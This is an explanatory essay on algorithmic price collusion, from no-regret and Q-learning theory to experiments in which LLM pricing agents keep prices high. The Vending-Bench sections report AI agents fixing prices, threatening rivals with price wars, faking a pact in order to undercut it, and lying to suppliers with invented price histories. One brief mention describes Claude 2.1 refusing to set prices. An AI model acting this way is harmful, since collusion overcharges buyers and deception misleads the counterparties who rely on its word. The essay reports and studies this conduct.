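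A seller's regret is the profit that the best fixed price would have earned against its rivals' actual prices, minus the profit the seller made. A strategy is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Two sellers that both stay at $3 fail this test. Each earns $100 a round but would have earned $150 by charging $2.50 against a rival at $3, so its regret is $50 a round. The calculation ignores the price war that the cut might have started, so a no-regret seller can't keep to an ordinary price pact.

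If both sellers use common kinds of no-regret strategy, prices become competitive. But prices can stay high if only one seller does and the other chooses its prices with that in mind. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) describes a way of randomising prices that helps to show why. Suppose supplying the product costs nothing, the highest possible price is 1, and the cheapest seller makes the only sale in each round. The competitive price is then practically 0.

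Seller B draws its price at random, so that the chance of it being above any price p between 0.368 and 1 is 0.368/p. If seller A charges 0.50, it undercuts B 74 per cent of the time and earns 0.368 on average. If A charges 0.90, it undercuts B only 41 per cent of the time but earns the same average, as it would at any other price in the range. B can alter the probabilities very slightly so that a price just below 1 earns A the most, and if A is a no-regret seller, it will learn to charge that price.

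B then makes the sale whenever its random price is lower, which happens 63 per cent of the time, and it also earns 0.368 on average. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, although neither seller is threatening the other. B's prices don't depend on what A has done, and A is only looking for the most profitable price. A can't earn more against B's prices, and B wouldn't gain by undercutting more often, because A's program would learn to charge less.

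A would adjust in the same way to any change in the market, and its program has no rule for protecting a high price. A ban on retaliation would therefore not change either strategy, though one could call A's adjustment a kind of punishment. Under Harrington's definition, this might not be collusion, even though both sellers competently pursue their own profit and the buyer pays far more than the competitive price.

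### One seller that stops playing along

No-regret strategies can also bring prices down, particularly with many sellers. In Collina and colleagues' model, N programs have reached an equilibrium in which none could earn noticeably more by changing its strategy. Then a person takes over pricing for one firm and follows a no-regret strategy, while the other programs carry on as before.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for the seller with the lowest profit. The highest price is 1 and there is one sale per round, so the sellers' profits add up to at most 1, and this seller earns at most 1/N. Changing its strategy can't raise its profit by much, because the programs were in equilibrium. Call its new profit c. Since the seller has no regret, no fixed price p would have earned more than c, so the lowest of its rivals' prices can have been above p in at most a fraction c/p of rounds. Averaging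 over all possible prices shows that the rivals' lowest price was at most c + c × ln(1/c) on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The buyer never pays more than that price. If c is 1/N, the limit is

(ln N + 1) / N.

With two sellers, this is (0.693 + 1)/2, or about 0.85 of the highest possible price. With ten, it is (2.303 + 1)/10, or about 0.33 of the highest possible price. Both figures assume that costs are zero, that many rounds have passed, and that the available prices are close enough together.

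Collina and colleagues' theorem covers any seller whose profit is no higher than the median, but it establishes the formula only up to a constant factor. With ten sellers, the median seller could have been earning as much as 1/6 instead of 1/10. The same calculation then gives a limit of about 0.47, so 0.33 isn't a guaranteed limit for every seller the theorem covers.

Several no-regret sellers have a much larger effect. If M sellers use such strategies, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the other sellers do. This limit is 0.74 for two such sellers and 0.09 for five.

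The theorem has exceptions when only one seller switches. If that seller was earning the highest profit, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. It can also stay close to 1 if the other programs notice the change and form a new equilibrium around it. The theorem is therefore most reassuring for large markets where programs can't adapt. In a market with two sellers, even the basic result allows a price only 15 per cent below the maximum.

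### Traders that can't see each other's orders

Pricing programs usually know what their rivals charged, but traders in a financial market often see only the price that results from everybody's orders. Calvano and colleagues warn that their analysis can't be applied directly to financial markets, but a hypothetical case shows how both punishment and failed learning could matter there. Suppose several Q-learning traders have private information about what an asset is worth. Each makes money by buying when the price is too low, but large orders push the price towards the true value and reduce everyone's profit. The traders could collude by keeping their orders small. Their extra profit would come from the people who trade without the information.

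If there were little random trading, an unusually large price movement would be good evidence that somebody had placed a large order. The programs might then learn to trade cautiously until the price moved too far, and to respond by trading aggressively for a while. This would resemble the punishment in a price war, except that the programs would react to the price and not to a rival's visible action. They could also punish when nobody had defected, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note can happen when competitors can't observe each other perfectly.

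If there were a lot of random trading, the programs couldn't infer enough about their rivals' actions from the price for such threats to work. They could still end up trading too cautiously. If an aggressive order loses money through bad luck, a program may underrate it and never try it again. If an order does well through good luck, the program will repeat it and soon correct its estimate. Only the errors caused by bad luck would therefore last, and if aggressive orders had the more variable results, the programs would abandon them too readily. If all the programs shared this bias, they would trade less and could earn more than under competition, without having learned anything about each other.

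## Do language models keep prices high when they cannot talk to each other?

A Q-learning seller starts with no information about markets, so it needs hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including some about pricing and competition. A firm can describe the task in a few sentences and have the model set prices the same day, so the objection that learning takes too long to matter doesn't apply. But an LLM agent has to interpret an instruction instead of maximising a formula as a Q-learning program does, and small changes in the instruction can change the price.

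### How an LLM agent sets a price

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put LLM agents into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used to study Q-learning. The competitive price in that market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

Every round, each seller's agent receives a long message. It begins with the goal of maximising the user's long-run profit, followed by the cost of a unit and a price above which no customer would buy. A table lists both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. The message also contains two short files that the agent wrote in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. It ends with instructions for the agent to explain its thinking, rewrite both files and name a price.

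The files matter because an LLM has no memory of earlier calls. When GPT-4 set prices as the only seller, it settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs with the files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after each round.

The message doesn't include the demand formula, identify the rival as a program, or mention cooperation or retaliation. The agents can influence each other only through their prices.

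Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that could find the best price when it had no rival. After 100 rounds, GPT-4 nearly always earned at least 99 per cent of the maximum profit. Another of the five, Claude 2.1, ended two of its three runs by refusing to set a price. In one refusal, it said that its advice could manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

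### Two versions of the same instruction

Fish and colleagues told every agent to pursue long-run profit and explore many pricing strategies. In the first version of the instructions, they added that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. In the second, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. They ran 21 markets for 300 rounds with each version and averaged the results of the last 50 rounds.

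Prices were above the competitive level with both instructions. With the second, they averaged 1.69, nearly halfway to the monopoly price. With the first, prices were higher still, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and profits were close to a monopolist's. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied slightly at random and when one seller had a better product. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first instruction, and prices averaged 1.79.

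Only the second instruction stated that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. But when Fish and colleagues gave new agents one instruction or the other and asked whether this was true, the agents answered yes every time. The added information therefore doesn't explain the difference, so the wording must have changed how much weight the agents gave it.

The same thing happened in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Agents told that lower bids bring higher profits kept an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents told that higher bids win more often.

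A merchant could therefore raise prices without intending to, and asking the model about collusion beforehand wouldn't help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no and called collusion illegal and unethical.

Firms may also let software choose the wording of their agents' instructions. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose instructions a program repeatedly revised to increase profit. Their prices became more stable than those of ordinary agents, and they kept colluding in markets the program had not used for the revisions. The revised instructions included advice to keep a steady discount relative to the rival.

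### Are the agents avoiding a price war?

To find out why agents didn't undercut each other more, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for the phrases "price war" and "pricing war". Only 239 of 88,419 sentences contained either phrase, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the first instruction, which had led to higher prices.

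An agent might write such sentences without acting on them. The researchers therefore reset each market to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a warning against price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the original prices. Plans that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. In both experiments the researchers also erased the agents' insights, which could have affected prices by itself. But prices moved in opposite directions, so the plans must have made a difference.

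The effect is modest, at less than a fifth of the gap between the competitive price and the average price of 1.69, though the agents may have taken price wars into account even when they didn't write about them.

There is less evidence that the agents would fight a price war. In the later rounds, when a rival's price was lower by 0.10, an agent with the first instruction charged about 0.01 less in the next round. Because agents also tended to stay near their own last price, a permanent cut of 0.10 would eventually lower the other seller's price by about 0.02, which would hardly deter anyone from cutting. These averages may hide sharper reactions to large cuts, but they leave it unclear whether the agents met Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires punishment. Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without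 human design.

### Agents that differ in patience or information

Two copies of one model with identical instructions may coordinate unusually easily. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices persist when the agents differ. They used an openly available reasoning model from DeepSeek in the same market, with ten runs for each pairing. A run ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

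| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Larger and smaller versions of the model | 1.78 | 21% |
| LLM agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| LLM agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

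The instructions set the discount factor, δ, at 0.95 for patient agents and at 0 for impatient agents, so that only the current round's profit counted for the impatient ones. When both agents were impatient, they competed, as theory predicts. Fish and colleagues had found almost no effect when they told agents simply to prefer earlier profit. The two results are compatible, because in theory a seller with a slight preference for earlier profit should still collude. Their vaguer instruction also made agents 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans, perhaps because it drew attention to the future.

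Differences in information matter because a seller can't punish an undercut that it doesn't notice. Keppo and colleagues give a formula for this that also fits the market with prices of $3 and $2.50. If m is the probability that the rival notices an undercut, the high price can last only if

δ ≥ 50 / (50 + 25m).

The threshold is 2/3 if the rival always notices and 0.8 if it notices half the time. In a typical run with unequal information, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at 1.55 to take some of the first agent's customers.

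Keppo and colleagues conclude that a Q-learning rival prevents collusion, because those pairs never reached a stable pattern. The prices support this less clearly. When the rival was a Q-learning program that was still learning, prices were 8 per cent above the competitive level. That is slightly higher than in the experiment with unequal information, where Keppo and colleagues consider collusion weakened but still present. The 8 per cent figure also uses only the lower of the two sellers' final prices.

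The results also depend on the model. When Keppo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. The average price fell to 2.00 when the agents differed in patience and to 2.09 when they had different information. Buyers gained only a little, because these prices were still above the monopoly price. The sellers probably gained too, because the lower prices were closer to the most profitable one. Under the demand formula, a seller earns 0.24 when both charge 2.31 and 0.33 when both charge 2.00.

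### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with up to five patient agents. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table gives both benchmarks for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price |
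| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged the monopoly price of 2.00, although they may have chosen it only because it is a round number. Prices converged after an average of 195 rounds with two sellers and 542 with four, but never converged with five. The price increase with five sellers was about 15 per cent by the right benchmark. Keppo and colleagues put it at 3 per cent, which would suggest that competition had almost returned. Adding sellers makes high prices harder to sustain, but five sellers are not enough to eliminate them.

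### Four models from four companies

Real competitors may well buy their software from different companies. In Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four sellers used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee tested eleven combinations. In four, every seller used the same model; in six, two sellers used one model and two used another; and in one, each seller used a different model. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column counts runs in which prices had almost stopped changing.

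| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
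| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Gemini and Claude kept prices high by starting high and later mostly ceasing to adjust. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In the first 30 rounds, both lowered their prices quickly and responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting their own prices. After that, they hardly changed their prices and responded to only about one undercut in five. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, prices settled at the opening level of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

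DeepSeek was the most likely to undercut its rivals, and half of its markets ended near the competitive price. GPT sellers kept moving their prices towards their rivals' most recent ones, so their prices drifted, usually upwards.

It isn't clear why prices stayed high in the settled Gemini and Claude markets. If one seller had cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price, its profit would have risen from 0.20 to 0.34 in that round, and after the early rounds its rivals probably wouldn't have retaliated. The agents may have remembered the early retaliation through their notes, or they may have stopped looking for a better price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised a similar doubt about Q-learning.

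Lee's results also show the risk of inferring a model's strategy from its vocabulary. "Price war" appeared in DeepSeek's notes in 53 per cent of rounds and in Claude's in 4 per cent, yet Claude kept prices much higher. DeepSeek may have used the phrase so often because it was in a price war. Fish and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the plans and measuring the effect on the price.

### Who collects the profit?

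When two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that could keep them high. In its markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. DeepSeek's slightly lower price won it many more customers, and Gemini rarely responded.

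Fish and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they paired agents given their two different instructions. The agent with the second instruction charged less than its rival and earned more. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the larger model established the high price first, but later settled slightly below its partner, at 1.75 to 1.80, and earned more. The seller that charges slightly less usually earns more in these markets, but that seller isn't always the follower.

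Lee agrees with Keppo and colleagues that using different models doesn't by itself restore competition. In Lee's study, the average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both studies also found that a single kind of erratic seller could stop prices from settling, whether it was a Q-learning program or GPT. The studies differ in emphasis because Lee gave all agents the same goal and data, whereas Keppo and colleagues got their largest reductions between LLM agents by changing the goal or the data.

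Some of Lee's smaller comparisons are uncertain. The market with Gemini and GPT had an index of 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the next ten. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, no particular mixture had a significant effect by his main test, although the market with all four models was significantly less collusive by another test.

Other evidence suggests that Lee goes too far in calling collusion a property of the model. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine models in two-seller markets and scored them on an index where negative scores indicate destructive competition. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model Lee used, scored 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, 0.98, and GPT-5 scored 0.56. All the open-source models scored below −0.4, including a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Keppo and colleagues'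 agent, built on the same Qwen model with additional training in reasoning, kept prices high. That training may not be the reason, because the prompts and set-ups also differed, but the results show that a model's name and size don't determine how it will set prices.

### How a firm connects the model to its market

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which the cheaper seller takes every customer, so a seller charging $2.50 leaves none for a rival charging $3. Most standard learning programs end up pricing close to cost in such a market, but two copies of a common method called UCB kept prices near the maximum.

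Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using an LLM to set prices. One resembled the design of Fish and colleagues, in which the agent reads both sellers' past prices and names a new price every round. In the other, the firm consults the LLM only once every 25 rounds, which is cheaper. The LLM reads a summary of the profits its own prices have earned and assigns a probability to each possible price. A simple program draws each round's price at random using those probabilities.

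Two agents that saw the full record of prices could keep prices high, even though undercutting would have won the whole market. The full record makes it easy to notice and maintain a shared high price. Two agents that saw a summary moved towards the competitive price. In the summary, a failed attempt to raise the price appears only as a poor profit, so the agent tries lower prices next.

Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full record with one that couldn't see its rival's prices. The first agent sometimes posted a high price, and the second learned to stay profitably below it. The first then cut its price briefly to win some customers before raising it again, a pattern Bichler and colleagues call "anchor-and-harvest". Unlike Gemini in Lee's markets, the leader takes back some of the profit, and both sellers can keep their prices above cost without settling on one price.

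LLM agents also earned more than standard learning programs that learn only from their own profits, because those programs spend a long time trying prices almost at random. This gives firms a reason unrelated to collusion to adopt LLM agents. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price.

### Two sellers with the same adviser

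In the experiments so far, sellers had to react to each other's prices. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a theory in which two sellers can end up charging high prices because they take advice from the same model. The model's propensity is its internal bias towards recommending a high price, and its fidelity is how closely its answers follow that bias. Retraining changes the propensity over time.

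A simplified version with invented rules shows how this could work in the $3 and $2.50 market. In each round the model leans towards one of the two prices, and its propensity is the share of rounds in which it leans towards $3. This lean is the same for both sellers, and each seller's answer matches it with a probability equal to the fidelity, independently of the other's answer. The developer then retrains the model on the sellers' profits, so it leans more often towards the price that earned more on average.

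Suppose the propensity is 50 per cent and the fidelity 95 per cent. The sellers get the same answer if both answers match the lean or neither does, which happens in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of rounds. A seller told to charge $3 then earns

0.905 × $100 + 0.095 × $0 = $90.50

on average, while a seller told to charge $2.50 earns

0.905 × $75 + 0.095 × $150 = $82.13.

The high price has earned more, so retraining raises the model's propensity to recommend it. If the fidelity is only 90 per cent, sellers get different answers more often, and a seller told to charge the low price of $2.50 has more chances to take the whole market, so the low price earns more.

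| Fidelity | Propensity | Profit when told $3 | Profit when told $2.50 | Effect of retraining on propensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50% | $82.00 | $88.50 | Falls |
| 95% | 10% | $66.07 | $79.14 | Falls |
| 95% | 50% | $90.50 | $82.13 | Rises |
| 95% | 90% | $94.48 | $100.45 | Falls |
| 100% | Anything between 0 and 100% | $100.00 | $75.00 | Rises |

With these numbers, the threshold is a fidelity of about 92 per cent. Below that, repeated retraining leads to the low price whatever the starting propensity. At 95 per cent fidelity, a propensity that starts below about 20 per cent falls towards zero, while one that starts higher ends up near 85 per cent. Even in the second case, the model still recommends $2.50 nearly one time in five.

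Cao and Hu's own model also has a single competitive outcome below a threshold, two possible outcomes above it, and full collusion if fidelity is perfect. They note that the occasional low recommendations give the sellers plausible deniability. Retraining less often, on larger batches of results, makes collusion more secure if a model starts out favouring high prices. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out in a large batch, so chance is less likely to tip the model towards competition.

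In this account, neither seller needs to threaten the other. Undercutting looks unprofitable because both sellers usually receive the same advice, so the model gets few examples of one undercutting while the other charges $3. Firms might increase the fidelity for an innocent reason, such as wanting consistent answers to the same question.

Lee's experiment gives some support to the idea that copies of one model give matching advice. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at the same price, and so did all 220 Claude sellers, even though Lee left the models' randomness at its default setting. The part about retraining has less support. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' messages from being used to train the models, so something else must have caused the agents' high prices.

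### What the experiments have in common

Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, and Lee all used the demand formula from Calvano and colleagues' study of Q-learning, with the same cost and only a few sellers, so their results are less independent than the number of studies suggests. Fish and colleagues also think it plausible that published work on competition law, including papers like their own, influences how LLMs set prices. If so, an agent may behave differently in a market less like the ones researchers write about.

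In these markets, buyers respond to prices by a fixed rule, and no new seller enters when profits are high. If a real shop charged far more than its costs, competitors might enter and customers might learn to shop elsewhere. High prices may therefore last less time in real markets than in the experiments, especially where new sellers can enter easily. The experiments are more informative about markets with few sellers and high barriers to entry.

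The agents' instructions also mentioned only profit. Real firms care about their reputation and the law too, and their managers can overrule the software. Managers would probably step in if prices rose as far above the monopoly level as they did with GPT, because the firm would be losing money. They would have much less reason to interfere in the Claude markets, where profits were far above the competitive level. Human supervision is therefore less likely to correct high prices when they hurt only buyers.

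Lee acknowledges that his ranking of models will soon be out of date, and he tested only the cheapest ones. It is safer to conclude that some widely available models can keep prices high with ordinary instructions and no practice, and that the wording, the data and the choice of rivals can greatly change the result. All these experiments prevented the agents from exchanging messages, which a real market may not do.

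## What do AI agents do when they can make deals with their rivals?

Sellers that can write to each other can propose a high price instead of guessing which one a rival has in mind. They can also divide the products between them, threaten a price war or lie about what they will do next. Much of the evidence on how language models use these options comes from a simulated vending-machine business created by Andon Labs, an AI security company.

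### A year at the vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put a single language model in charge of a simulated vending machine to test whether it could stay coherent over a very long task. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent finds wholesalers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Under the agent's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

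In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and work together, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. The agents know that their rivals are AI systems, but not which model uses each human name, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option. This makes the Arena much like the market with prices of $3 and $2.50, where a pact and undercutting it both pay well. The agents made pacts, and broke many of them, even though they knew when the year would end. In theory, sellers who know which round is last should not be able to sustain a pact.

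### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

The first widely reported case came in February 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the model formed a cartel, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". Reports differ on the cartel's size. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions one partner, while the website Claude World says Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals.

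Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied it months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals that badly needed stock. The chocolate was a bad bargain that the rivals were free to refuse, but the advice about suppliers was deceptive. Only the pact on water took money from people who had no part in the deals.

Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, still fixed prices and divided up markets, but less often than its predecessors, and found none of the other deception they had shown. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion. It reasoned that the simulation allowed agents to message competitors, accepted the pact, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also sent messages threatening rivals with a price war if they left the agreed price, and told one rival that the rival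 had much less money to survive on. Such punishment is part of Harrington's definition of collusion.

At least one of the high prices that Opus 4.8 charged was a mistake rather than collusion. It kept its price for a Coke well above its competitors' even after sales stopped, describing this in its reasoning as "premium positioning", and it lost to both GPT-5.5 and the older Opus 4.7.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. A model like Opus 4.8 could therefore seem harmless when competing only with similar models, yet join a cartel if another model proposed one.

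GPT-5.5 may have refused out of self-interest rather than scruples. If two sellers agree on a high price, a third can profit by staying out of the pact and selling just below them. Fable 5, which proposed cartels, finished behind both its rivals.

Five games are too few to establish a rate, so Andon Labs ran 24 more simulations of a different business. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. Even after Andon Labs adjusted for this difference in volume, Fable 5 sent more than twice as many emails about coordination as Opus 4.8.

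### The $2.15 pact

In July 2026 Andon Labs ran six Arena games with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one pact. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within days. After the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

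Suppose 90 people a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, and split evenly if prices are equal. The number of buyers and the $1.60 in the last row are invented, but the other prices and the cost come from the game.

| Prices | Sol's profit | Opus's profit | Kimi's profit | Buyers pay in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 | $19.50 | $193.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 | $0 | $192.60 |
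| Sol and Opus charge $2.14, Kimi $2.15 | $28.80 | $28.80 | $0 | $192.60 |
| All charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 | $19.20 | $192.60 |
| All charge $1.60 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $144.00 |

The agreement itself harmed the buyers if the three agents would otherwise have charged less. Nobody knows what they would have charged, so the last row is only an illustration. Opus and Kimi accepted freely, so the agreement itself did not wrong them.

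Whether Sol deceived its rivals depends on when it decided to undercut them. If it had already decided when it made the offer, it led them to believe something it did not believe itself in order to keep their prices up, which fits Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. If it decided only afterwards, it broke a promise but hadn't lied. According to TechCrunch, Sol had realised that it could gain an edge by persuading its competitors to collude, which suggests that it planned the undercut from the start.

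Defection usually helps buyers, but here it saved them only one cent a bottle, because Sol had no need to go lower while its rivals kept to $2.15. In the table, the defection triples Sol's profit and leaves the buyers paying $48.60 a day more than they would at $1.60. A seller gains more from a price floor when only its rivals respect it, so although Sol cheated its rivals in the economists' sense of the word, its undercut was hardly a return to competition.

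Inc. Russia reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and that the next day Opus also cut its price to $2.14. This was ordinary price matching, and Opus owed nothing to Sol, which had already broken their agreement. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that it intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it for breaking an agreement that management should not have enforced even if Sol had kept it.

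The operator of Sol's machine lost nothing in the game, since it wanted money and got more. A real operator would be worse off, because a written offer to fix prices would have been sent in its name. Andon Labs wasn't cheated either, because the rules let agents cooperate. A pact therefore doesn't invalidate the score the way a stolen answer invalidates a test of hacking skill.

### Six games with cartels, then four without

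Sol proposed that pact, but Opus 5 colluded more persistently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The news aggregator TechFeed recounts that after breaking one agreement with Kimi, Opus 5 didn't tell Kimi for a week, during which both rivals were undercutting it.

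Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 also started selling goods wholesale and offered competitors discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it. It threatened those that refused with a price war. This gave Opus more control over rivals' prices than an agreement by email, because a rival that depends on it for stock risks both a price war and the loss of its supplies if it undercuts. Fable 5 had made a similar plan in June, to turn a competitor into a dependent customer.

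None of this was necessary to win. Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over the six games and still came first, while Opus 5 paid $8.54, according to TechRepublic.

In September, Andon Labs ran four games with the newer models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. None of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its reasoning and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

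The difference from July is probably not due to chance. If cartels were equally likely in all ten games, there would be a 1 in 210 chance that the six games with cartels were the six played in July. But the rivals changed along with the Claude model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5. Four games is also a small sample, since models that colluded in half of their games would have a 1 in 16 chance of forming no cartel in four games.

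The new models did deceive their suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. When Opus 5.5 was running a machine on its own, it asked its supplier for a discount on a soda that cost it $1.35, and the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as prices from several months of dealings with a distributor it had used for about three weeks.

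A detailed price history is a claim of fact that works only if the supplier believes it, unlike a buyer's statement that she can't go above $1.00, which every seller knows to discount. Albert Carr might still have called this bluffing, and some suppliers in the simulation do try to exploit the agent. The victims also differ from those of a cartel, since a lower wholesale price costs the supplier money and may even help the people who buy the soda. A model can therefore stop colluding without becoming honest, and a test that looked only for cartels would have found nothing wrong with any of the three models.

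### Pacts in a simpler market

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. Between three and eight agents played, each trying to maximise its own profit. They all had the same wholesale cost, and the game left out weather, refunds and suppliers.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

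The agreed minimum prices are explicit collusion under any definition. The price matching is less clearly collusion, though Anthropic calls it that too, because sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price when competition is fierce. The agents' wholesale cost was 10, so matching at 10.01 wouldn't hurt buyers, but matching at 15 would hurt them seriously. Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were or how many games it ran, so the experiment shows that agents will agree on prices if they can talk, but not how much buyers would lose.

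Anthropic thinks the agents collude so easily because they are similar. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on the same software project gave their copy of the code the same name. Similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could exchange messages, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which hurt them all. Agents from different companies, such as those in the Arena, have less reason to expect a rival to think as they do, and one side can more easily exploit the other when they make a pact.

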